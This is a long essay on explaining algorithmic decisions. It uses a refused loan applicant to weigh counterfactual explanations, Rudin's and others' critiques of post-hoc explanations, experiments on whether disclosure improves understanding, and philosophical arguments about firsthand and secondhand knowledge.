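This measure divides the change in each factor *k* by MADₖ and adds up the results. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values for that factor typically lie from the middle value. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a factor that varies a lot. The measure also favours solutions that alter few factors, which are easier to explain.

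Either of two changes would have got the man his loan. One fewer missed payment would have given him a score of 8 − 3 = 5, and an income of 55,000 would have given him 11 − 6 = 5. If the typical deviation is 10,000 for income and one for missed payments, the distances are 1.5 and 1, so the computer reports the missed payment. If incomes vary twice as much, the distance for income falls to 0.75 and the computer reports income, so he gets a different explanation even though neither he nor the formula has changed.

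He may not be able to act on either counterfactual. He can't undo a missed payment, though it may eventually drop off his record, and few people can raise their income by 15,000 at will. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what each person can change.

They tested the method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Adjusting the distance for how much each factor varies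 changed these to 3.5 and 2.9.

The counterfactuals for black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

### What the refused man now understands

Suppose that the lender gives the man both counterfactuals. He then knows two differences that would have changed the outcome and can plan his next application around them. If he missed only one payment but the lender's file lists two, he also knows that the error led to the refusal and can contest it. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the next one, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

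He is much worse at predicting other people's results. His sister earns 30,000 and has missed one payment. If he concludes that one missed payment is acceptable, he will encourage her to apply, and the lender will refuse her with 3 points. He also cannot tell which formula the lender uses, because both counterfactuals are true of the original formula and of the version with the nine-point penalty. Someone with three missed payments would need an income of 70,000 to pass under the first formula and 100,000 under the second.

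The applicant therefore understands something about his own refusal but very little about the lender's system. He doesn't know why missed payments count for as much as they do, or whether the lender considers other facts that both counterfactuals left unchanged. The advice may also stop being valid if the lender changes its program before he applies again.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", as the surrogate was about missed payments. If a surrogate matched the black box in every case, the lender could discard the black box and use the surrogate. Otherwise, the surrogate is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't be sure whether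 they are affected. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model it explains, and that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead.

For Rudin, even complete agreement between the outputs of a model and its explanation would not be enough, because the two could reach the same answers from different facts. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple formula that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a formula that includes race could approximate the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them. She prefers to call such formulas "summaries of predictions"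 rather than explanations.

An explanation can therefore be faithful to a system's outputs alone, or also to the way the system arrives at them. Anyone who can submit invented files to the system can measure how well the explanation matches its outputs, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether the explanation matches the process.

Rudin's dilemma works only if an explanation is a second model, which is how she says most researchers use the word. A counterfactual is not a model. Once someone has run the altered file through the lender's program, they know that the man would have passed with one missed payment. That statement is true even though it doesn't reproduce the program, because an explanation can avoid error by covering very little.

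An explanation of a closed system may also give too little information to be useful, another of Rudin's complaints. She shows two heat maps of the areas in a photograph that influenced an image classifier. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a transverse flute, but they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them.

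Her recommendation also depends on whether an interpretable model can work as well as a closed one. Rudin thinks it usually can when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, yet she reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests equally well. The rules would also lead to fewer data-entry mistakes because they need less information. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions much more by using interpretable models to find faults in the data.

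This is strong evidence for credit scoring, which uses the same kind of data. It is weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is harder even to define.

### The charge of counterfeit understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues similarly argue that post-hoc explanations are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction, or even causally related to those reasons. Such explanations leave doctors with the false impression that they understand the system better, which the article calls "ersatz understanding".

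The charge adds to Rudin's, because a wrong explanation that feels right also discourages people from asking further questions. The article describes how users build misleading stories around an explanation and become overconfident. It also warns that altering a few pixels of an image may produce a very different explanation that even experts can't account for. After a mistake, investigators with only post-hoc explanations could find it harder to trace the cause, particularly in a system that combines several black boxes.

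Babic and colleagues reach a different practical conclusion from Rudin's. For a program that detects irregular heartbeats, they would accept an unexplained black box if it is more accurate and well-designed trials show that it is safe. Where fairness is the main concern, as in deciding which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would give up some accuracy for an interpretable model. Lending seems closer to the dialysis case, since a lender also decides who gets something that many people want. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for researchers, who can use several rough approximations of a black box to generate hypotheses and then test them.

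### Replies from the philosophy of science

The philosopher Will Fleisher combines both criticisms into what he considers their best version:

1. An explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. It is also imperfectly faithful, since it sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
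4. Therefore, such explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and denies the third. Like Elgin, he argues that scientists learn a great deal from models that work differently from their targets and predict them imperfectly. In one of his examples, biologists explain how vampire bats evolved to share blood with bats that have not fed. Their model assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that the population is infinite. Both assumptions are wildly false, but they remove distractions and let biologists see that sharing benefits a bat in the long run if other bats share in return.

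In Fleisher's view, LIME offers the same benefits. It is simple enough to follow, and it sets minor factors to zero, which shows that they make no important difference. It also focuses on small changes, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

This refutes premise 3 as a general rule, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is a good one. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, and biologists know that bats do not reproduce asexually, but the refused man doesn't know that "six points per missed payment" is an average of three and nine. Fleisher would judge explanation models by the tests scientists apply to their own models, such as how well they predict, and he admits that many may fail now. LIME and another popular method, SHAP, can rank different factors as most important for the same decision. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a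 review of AI in clinical reasoning, such methods often disappoint doctors, partly because they give contradictory explanations and are sensitive to small changes in the input.

Andrés Páez, a philosopher at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, denies premise 3 because he holds that understanding does not require strict truth. He compares an approximation model to a subway map, which distorts distances and tunnel positions but must show the lines, stations and intersections correctly. He sets conditions on such models that Fleisher's argument does not emphasize. The approximation must fit the black box well enough for the purpose, its intended users must be able to understand it, and it must come with a full account of where it fails. The surrogate for the refused man would meet the last condition if it came with a warning that it may be wrong for other incomes.

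Páez is much less impressed by methods that change inputs and observe the results. He thinks they support only weak generalisations, and that genuine reasoning about what would have happened requires some knowledge of how the model works. For these methods, he comes close to agreeing with premise 3. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, prefer counterfactuals to local approximations. They doubt that ordinary people can use local approximations, and value counterfactuals because people can use them without knowing anything about the model.

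The loan case partly supports each side. The statement that the man would have passed with one missed payment isn't a generalisation, so Páez's criticism doesn't apply until the man uses the statement to advise his sister.

### Explanation as communication

The sociologist Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, rejects an assumption behind premise 3, that an explanation has to represent what happens inside the system. People routinely explain themselves without revealing their thoughts, let alone their neural connections. Following fellow sociologist Niklas Luhmann, she treats an explanation as a further communication that restates something in terms the other person can use. It succeeds if that person understands enough "to respond, object, elaborate". On this view, a machine can be explainable while remaining opaque, and different people should get different explanations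 of the same output.

This account describes well what an applicant does with an explanation, and it explains why one that is good for him may be useless to an engineer. But it is too weak as a standard. The lender that scores people by postcode but blames their debts would meet it, since an applicant could respond, object and elaborate at length about his debts. Esposito herself concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the results in the right way. She also wants explanations to let people control and contest decisions, which they can do only if the stated reason made a difference to the decision. Fleisher makes this a requirement, so a lender that blames low income when something else drove the decision has not given the applicant the explanation it owes him, however well he understands the one he received.

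### How much fidelity an explanation needs

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how useful unfaithful explanations are in medicine. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that such explanations only approximate a system's reasoning, but argue that they are still useful. A doctor who can predict how a changed input would affect the output has some causal understanding of the system, even if she knows nothing about its mechanism. They add that people rely on human experts' explanations, which also often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. They suggest combining several explanations to make misleading ones less likely, and describe post-hoc methods as one tool among others.

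Some of the evidence they report counts against their case. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. The comparison with human experts is also limited, since a patient can question a doctor and the doctor's colleagues can examine her reasons, while a surrogate provides only the formula it was built to produce.

In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may create misplaced confidence, and they criticise evaluations that treat users' satisfaction as a sign that trust is justified. They also relate the kind of explanation to its purpose. A list of influential factors may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment needs a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism. The paper is a conceptual review and contains no measurements.

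The same reasoning applies to loans. An applicant who is refused needs an explanation that matches the lender's decisions for very similar applicants, but he doesn't need the formula. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender uses race needs an explanation that matches how the lender makes its decisions. A surrogate model could predict every decision correctly and still mislead her about how they were made.

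## Experiments on what people understand when shown more

To find out how often disclosure fails to produce understanding, for whom, and in which forms, researchers have given some people more information than others and compared the results. The best of these experiments give participants a task, such as predicting an output, because people's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable.

### Showing people a model's formula

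Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model that used this formula (in dollars):

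price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

One group saw the formula and the model's predictions, while another saw only the predictions. Two more groups worked with a model that used eight facts about each apartment, one with its formula and one without. A fifth group had no model. After rounding, the two models gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from what people saw.

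In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-factor formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The eight-factor formula did not help in the same way. In an analysis the team had not planned in advance, people who saw it made the worst guesses of the four groups with a model.

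Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Yet people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who worked with the hidden eight-factor model. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

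The researchers invented the last apartment so that the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at 1,516,000 dollars. With one bathroom, the price would be 816,000 dollars, so the model was adding 700,000 dollars for two bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. Anyone with the formula could work this out, but the estimates of people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who did not. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and it recurred in the second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices at a tenth of the New York level.

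Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the numbers in the formula to notice the strange layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. Those who then saw a formula were as good at correcting the model's mistakes as those who did not. In the fourth, with 800 people, half read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they had not read the warning. Among those who had, the team found no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not.

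These results fit the idea that the formula distracted people from the apartment. They come from laypeople who earned at most $2.50 and worked with simple linear models, so they may not apply to professional valuers. The formula helped the researchers because they were looking for a flaw in the model. The large amount it added for each bathroom showed them what kind of apartment the model would misprice.

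People can misread even a simple diagram of a model. Sokol and Vogt describe a 2022 study in which Bell and colleagues showed people a diagram of a decision tree and asked which factor mattered most. People tended to choose the factor in the top question, which is not necessarily the most important one. If a lender's tree began by asking whether an applicant rents, a rejected applicant might conclude that she was refused the loan because she rents, even if her answer made no difference to the result.

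### Describing a system in words

Organisations often disclose a system by describing it in prose. In *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) studied 55 research conference abstracts describing language software for the general public, such as translation programs and news readers. Four doctoral students rated how well each abstract explained the system's task, its workings and its data. Ten online workers then read each abstract and rated their own understanding on a five-point scale.

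When an abstract explained the task well, readers rated their understanding of both the task (correlation 0.49) and how the system works (0.40) higher. When it explained the workings well, neither rating was significantly higher. Although readers probably need to know what a system is for before they can follow how it works, Saxon and colleagues call the link between describing the task and understanding the workings illusory. A detailed description of translating French into Arabic, for example, contains nothing about the network that does the translating.

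The team also hid each abstract and asked readers which of several pieces of text had appeared in it. A computer-generated score for how closely the writing resembled everyday English predicted how well readers thought they understood the system, but not how much they remembered. Plain writing may have made the abstracts feel clearer without making them more memorable.

The team acknowledges that memory for phrases is a poor measure of understanding. The workers also spent an average of only 35 seconds on each survey, and the abstracts differed in many ways besides how much they explained. The study therefore shows which descriptions readers felt they understood, but not that describing the task caused them to understand more.

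### Rules that help and rules that harm

Experiments on machine-learned rules measure understanding more directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that people in the 2018 experiment by Muggleton's team could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples. A relational concept, such as "grandparent", describes how things are related to one another. Participants could apply the concept to new cases after they read a definition that a program had learned.

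Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that rules of this kind can also make people worse at a task. They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players claim territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise kept people from relying on what they already knew. In earlier trials with the ordinary game, the team had found no consistent effect, partly because many participants already played well.

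A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online workers who had done neither very well nor very badly on a first test. During training, one group saw only which moves were correct. The other also saw the program's rules, translated into words and pictures. Everyone then took a second test of 15 positions.

People who had seen the rules did better on wins in two moves (p = 0.028, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rules had no effect) but worse on wins in three moves (p = 0.005). The rules made no difference to wins in one move.

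Ai and colleagues explain this by proposing a "cognitive window", in which a rule helps if people can learn it and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The rule for two-move wins meets both conditions. Players following it choose a move that gives them two pairs and leaves their opponent with none, where a pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The rule for one-move wins saves no effort, because players can look for the winning territory themselves. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full. From participants' written answers, the team estimated that online workers could take in about two clauses and university students about four. People who had learned only part of the rule may have applied it wrongly.

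The written answers also suggest that explaining is a harder test than choosing. Nobody explained a three-move win well, although participants had chosen the right move in about half or more of those cases.

The groups were small, the researchers had selected people of middling ability, and everyone played the same game. A *p*-value of 0.028 is also weak evidence when a study makes several comparisons. The statistical evidence is stronger for the harm from the longest rule than for the benefit from the shorter one.

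### Explanations written by language models

In these studies, people had to turn the program's rules into readable explanations by hand. In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues tried to automate this with large language models. The task was to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit. A program had learned a strategy for choosing the best first test, which rules out about half of the possible faults whatever its result. Language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned the strategy into plain English, and the researchers checked the explanations for errors.

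The team analysed results from 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Participants then chose the first test in 15 new problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. All 15 problems call for the same strategy. A participant's score depended on how much uncertainty the chosen test would remove.

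The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem, so the language models' explanations gave no measurable advantage over learning without an explanation. Yet the three language models that acted as judges had rated such explanations highly, even above the handwritten explanations that had helped people in the disguised game. Two of the judges had also written explanations for the study, so they were partly rating their own work.

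An exploratory analysis suggested that short explanations helped some people. Among the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who read none, and clearly higher than those who read the language models' versions. The experts had written only a few words about the central rule, while the language models' explanations were longer and more elaborately structured. But this result comes from dividing a fairly small sample into even smaller groups, so it needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

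### Explanations of single predictions

Explanations in credit scoring usually concern one decision, and their readers may be professionals or the public. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools and surveyed another 197. One tool builds a readable model that, like the pneumonia model, displays a curve for each factor. The other, SHAP, divides a prediction among the factors that contributed to it. Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. The study shows that technical training does not ensure a correct reading of the charts, but it does not show how well the participants would have done without the tools.

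Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave SHAP explanations to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Each explanation covered a single prediction, and participants had to work out how the whole model behaved from several of them. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it, as in the studies of the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop shows that they had been overconfident, but they may still have learned something from the explanations.

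In 2020, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* tested whether people could use explanations to tell which model was more accurate. The simplest method, a form of linear regression, gave the best results. The number of factors in the explanation had no detectable effect, whereas in the apartment experiments people had much more trouble predicting the longer formula's output. The amount of detail people can handle therefore seems to depend partly on the task.

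*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on how explanations affect people's use of advice. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Participants made a first judgement, received advice from an AI model, and made a final decision. For 102 of them, the advice came with a SHAP explanation. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the advice was right only half the time.

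Across twelve cars, participants gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice about once on average, and corrected a wrong judgement 0.6 times. People who received explanations rated the AI model as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. But with those two attitudes held constant, people who rated the model as more transparent followed less wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage scrutiny and excessive trust at the same time.

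The evidence for the last step is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links between people's attitudes and their decisions are correlations. The correlation between receiving an explanation and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. They measured how transparent the advice felt but did not test whether anyone could predict the model's answers or say what would have changed them. The experiment shows that explanations can make a system feel more transparent even when half of its advice is wrong.

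### Mortgage forms and other mandatory disclosures

Lawmakers required disclosures long before they worried about algorithms, and some of the best evidence on how well disclosures work comes from mortgage forms. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested the forms that American lenders had to provide at the time. They gave 819 recent mortgage customers either these forms or a prototype of their own, and asked questions about the loans the forms described.

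Many people who had recently taken out a mortgage could not find basic facts in the official disclosure forms. About half could not identify the loan amount, two-thirds did not realise that they would owe a penalty for refinancing within two years, and nearly nine in ten could not identify the total up-front charges.

Readers of the prototype answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 61 percent for readers of the official forms. A disclosure form can therefore improve measured understanding if it puts the important facts where people can find them. But the loans were hypothetical, and people could tell from the questions what to look for, so the study does not show that borrowers would read the prototype as carefully at home or choose a cheaper loan because of it.

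The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that better forms can solve the problem. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they review disclosure requirements in areas such as consumer credit, medical consent and contract terms, and conclude that these requirements usually fail. People often do not read the documents, and many who do read them do not understand them. Simplifying the documents can only help so much, because the decisions themselves are complicated. People also have to divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive, so a form that works well in a test may have little effect in everyday life.

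The prototype is good evidence against the claim that people cannot understand disclosures about complicated products. It is weaker evidence against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about attention, since Lacko and Pappalardo's participants had agreed to read it. The apartment experiments suggest that attention matters even when people have agreed to take part, because participants looking at a short formula failed to notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

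### Which disclosures worked, and for whom

The clearest gains in measured understanding came from the two-factor formula, the machine-learned definition in the 2018 experiment, and the redesigned mortgage form. The rule for two-move wins and the experts' short explanations of circuits also seemed to help, though the evidence for them is weaker. All five gave people something they could use directly in the task that followed. The eight-factor formula and the rule for three-move wins also contained true and relevant information, but people did worse with them.

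Short disclosures do not help everyone equally. The experts' explanations seemed to help only people who had started well, perhaps because the others were still struggling with the circuits. Professional experience does not guarantee understanding either, since the data scientists had difficulty with their charts.

People sometimes became more confident that they understood a system when their understanding had not improved or had not been tested. People who read a good description of a task also felt that they knew how the system worked, and people judging car prices felt that unreliable advice was more transparent when it came with explanations. If a lender asked applicants how clear its letters were, it could get excellent ratings for letters that taught them nothing.

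Most of these experiments used models far simpler than today's large neural networks. The findings about raw disclosure are probably not too pessimistic as a result, since people who struggled with eight factors would hardly do better with millions of weights. The findings about explanations written by language models are less secure, because the models in the 2025 trial are well behind current ones, which might write shorter and better explanations, especially for a reader whose background they know. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with people to find out, since a high rating from another language model would not show that the explanations were better.

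The loan applicant's three-factor scorecard is much closer to the two-factor formula than to a network. If the lender published it, the applicant could probably learn to predict its decisions. But she might not notice that her file lists the same late payment twice unless the lender asked her to check the entries before showing her the score.

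## Whether explanation puts secondhand knowledge above firsthand

The experiments suggest that people often learn more from a short account written for their task than from a fuller disclosure. A lender might decide to stop publishing its scoring program and write better letters instead. Ida Koivisto sees a loss in this even if every letter is clear and true. Applicants could at least in principle inspect the published program themselves, but they would then have to take the lender's word.

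### Koivisto's argument

Knowledge is *firsthand* if it comes from a person's own observation or reasoning, and *secondhand* if she takes it on someone else's word. In her interview with FCAI, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, Koivisto said that transparency favours the firsthand kind, and put its promise as "Do not believe what I say, see for yourself". If explanations replaced transparency, the promise would turn into "do not believe what you see, let me explain instead". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

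1. Transparency ranks what people see for themselves above what others tell them.
2. An explanation is something that others tell them.
3. Therefore, whoever replaces transparency with explanation ranks what people hear from others above what they see.

Premise 1 describes an ideal, which disclosure may or may not meet. Koivisto (2021), in *Miksi läpinäkyvyyden ihanne globalisoituu?*, an article on why the ideal is spreading globally, writes that someone who sees with her own eyes what goes on in the chambers of power needs no reasons or explanations and can act on what she has witnessed. Koivisto (2022), in *The transparency paradox questioning an ideal*, describes a promise of immediate seeing and understanding. Koivisto, in *The Digital Rear Window*, even calls transparency the opposite of trust, because people who know what is happening have no need to trust anyone. A voter who watches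 the count does not have to rely on the officials' honesty, as she would if she heard the result on the radio.

The conclusion does not quite follow. A patient may read the leaflet in a box of pills instead of a chemical analysis because she couldn't use the analysis, without thinking the leaflet is better evidence. Likewise, someone could replace disclosure with explanation because few applicants can read a program, and still hold that seeing something is better than being told about it whenever people can understand what they see. Telling people "you won't understand what you see" is different from telling them "do not believe what you see". Koivisto's wording fits best where an explanation overrides something the hearer already has good evidence for.

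### Juries, borrowed opinions and experts

Philosophers have ranked seeing something above hearing about it since antiquity. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates considers a court that judges a robbery. The jurors did not see the crime, and the lawyers have only until the water clock runs out to persuade them. Socrates concludes that if the jurors reach the right verdict, they have a true opinion but not knowledge.

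Socrates gives two reasons, which the classicist Myles Burnyeat thought were in tension. One is that lawyers persuade people without teaching them, which suggests that a patient teacher could have given the jurors knowledge through words alone. The other is that only an eyewitness can know about a robbery, in which case no teacher could help. Nawar, in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, proposes that both reasons have the same basis, which is that the jurors do not act from an epistemic virtue (roughly, a good intellectual character trait).

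The same distinction applies to the loan applicant's questions. She was not there when the program read her file, so she has to rely on a record or on somebody's word about which debts it listed. But the lender can teach her that debt payments of 45 percent take 45 points from her and leave her five short of a pass, and once she has followed the subtraction, she no longer needs the lender's word for it.

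The English philosopher John Locke was stricter about borrowed opinions. He wrote in 1690 that "the floating of other mens Opinions in our brains" gives us no more knowledge, even if the opinions are true. He thought we could as reasonably hope to see with other people's eyes as to know by their understanding. But he accepted that other people's testimony could make a belief probable.

Few philosophers now accept his standard, because it would leave people knowing very little. Nobody would know her own date of birth, for example, since nobody knows it firsthand. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He argues that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. He adds that it is sometimes irrational for a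 layperson to think for herself rather than defer to an expert.

Elizabeth Fricker, an Oxford philosopher, also accepts that people can know something by trusting a speaker, but in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (2006) she requires that somebody know it, or have known it, in some other way. Hearsay about a robbery can give people knowledge only if it goes back to a witness or to someone who worked out what happened.

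With an opaque network, there may be nobody who knows firsthand why it made a decision. The lender's analyst may know from her own tests that the network predicted repayment well for ten thousand past borrowers, and she can pass that on. But if she doesn't know why it refused this applicant, she can't pass on the reason, and any reason stated confidently in a letter is a guess.

Philosophers of science disagree about how serious this gap is. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, thinks nobody has reconciled the use of essentially opaque AI tools with the view that science rests on trust between people who can answer for their work. On her account, someone must be able to explain on request how a tool arrives at its classifications. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people, but argues that researchers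 can take responsibility for an opaque tool and that Koskinen overlooks how opaque humans are. If he is right, the analyst can properly vouch for the network's record, though still not for a reason she does not know.

### Whether telling can pass on understanding

The applicant wants to understand her refusal as well as know about it, but philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds in *On Epistemology* (2009) that people can give understanding to others only indirectly, as a good teacher does by recreating the conditions in which a student may reach it.

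Alison Hills reaches a similar view through an example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat, begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong, and accepts a reliable friend's word that it is. She may now know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why. If the friend adds a reason, Eleanor can repeat it, but she still has to grasp for herself how it supports the conclusion and what it implies for other cases. Hills counts such abilities as part of understanding, and people rarely acquire abilities just by being told something.

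Kenneth Boyd is more hopeful. In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), he argues that some understanding is *easy*, meaning that a hearer can get it from testimony without much further work. Someone who hears that the shop is shut because the owner is on holiday understands at once why it is shut. In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), Federica Malfatti argues that even a speaker who does not understand a theory can convey it well enough for a hearer to understand something through it. A clerk who reads the scorecard aloud without following it could therefore help an applicant who is good at arithmetic.

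Both sides can accept that the hearer has to do some work to understand what she hears, and that how much depends on the subject and on what she already knows. Pritchard's son got almost nothing from the words "faulty wiring", whereas an electrician would have needed no further explanation. Most adults would find the subtraction on the scorecard easy, in Boyd's sense, but perhaps no sentence would let a hearer understand a network that combines hundreds of inputs.

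Zagzebski's and Hills's doubts count against Koivisto's argument. If nobody can understand something just by taking another person's word for it, then an applicant who understands why the lender refused her has worked it out through her own reasoning, with the lender's help, and her understanding is firsthand. A successful explanation would then give people firsthand knowledge, and only a failed one would leave them with nothing except the speaker's word.

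An *epistemic authority* is a person whose word others have reason to accept over their own judgement. According to Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the fact that such a person believes something should replace the hearer's own reasons, not just be added to them. On this view, a patient who trusts a cardiologist's reading of a scan should not average it with her own impression. Christoph Jäger replied in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that this suits people who only want true beliefs. Those who want to understand need their own reasons, so he prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps others gain insight.

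Neither account requires the loan applicant to stop believing what she sees. Zagzebski requires the hearer to judge conscientiously that she is more likely to get the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. The applicant may reasonably judge this about repayment statistics, but she has no reason to judge it about whether she repaid her car loan in March. She should also be wary of the lender's motives, since a lender that wants to avoid complaints has an interest in which reason she hears.

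### Disclosure also passes through other hands

Premise 1 assumes that disclosure lets people see for themselves. Koivisto is a leading critic of this assumption. *The Digital Rear Window* starts from the glass wall of a Toronto apartment where she spent the first pandemic lockdown. A window can show a street because a street has a visible form, which government and power lack. Officials have to produce reports, statistics and other documents to make them visible, so the public sees those documents rather than government or power itself.

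Koivisto calls this condition *icono-ambivalence*. The ideal of transparency is iconoclastic, since it involves distrust of images and a promise to tear away veils, but in practice transparency is iconophilic because it depends on images that somebody has deliberately made. People who demand transparency therefore want, in her words, "firsthand knowledge through an avenue that can only provide secondhand knowledge", and they easily forget that they are relying on images. She borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Mattijs van de Port, who observes that people call a photograph of themselves unflattering but do not say this of their reflection, because they do not think of the reflection as an image.

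Whoever makes the images also has an interest in them. Koivisto notes in her Finnish article that "you're so transparent" is an everyday reproach to people whose real motives show through. People admire transparency only when somebody has planned it. An uncontrolled leak may come closer to the truth but rarely earns the institution approval, which Koivisto calls the trade-off between truth and legitimacy. Flyverbom (2016) similarly treats transparency projects as a way of managing what others can see, and Koivisto (2020), in *Thinking inside the box*, argues that transparency about automated decisions is always partly a performance. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, adds that experts under observation may confine themselves to reasons that outsiders can follow.

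This criticism applies less to software than to government. A ministry's annual report only describes the ministry, but a copy of a scoring program does exactly what the original does. If the lender publishes its program, an expert can run the applicant's file through it and see whether it gives the same score. She still has to trust that the lender published the version it uses and did not leave out a later step, such as an employee overriding some results. But she can test much of what the lender told her, which a reader of the annual report cannot.

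Most applicants cannot carry out that test. An applicant who opens the file of weights learns firsthand that it contains certain numbers, but she has to ask an expert what they mean or wait for a journalist to write about them. What she learns about her refusal is therefore secondhand whether the lender discloses the program or explains it, though disclosure lets her choose whom to believe.

### Explanations that the hearer can check

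According to Premise 2, an explanation is one more thing that people hear from others. They do hear it from others, but they need not keep relying on the speaker to believe it. Someone who accepts testimony believes it because she trusts the speaker, but if she is given an argument, she can follow the steps and believe the conclusion for those reasons instead. Similarly, if a friend points out a misprint on a page, the reader learns of it from the friend and then sees it herself.

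Explanations of loan decisions fall at various points between firsthand and secondhand knowledge. With the scorecard and her own figures, the applicant can check the arithmetic behind her score. If she is told only "your existing debts are too high", she can check that she has debts, but not that they made the difference. The man whom the second lender refused can check even less. He hears that one fewer missed payment would have got him the loan, but because the formula is secret, he can test this only by applying again with a better record.

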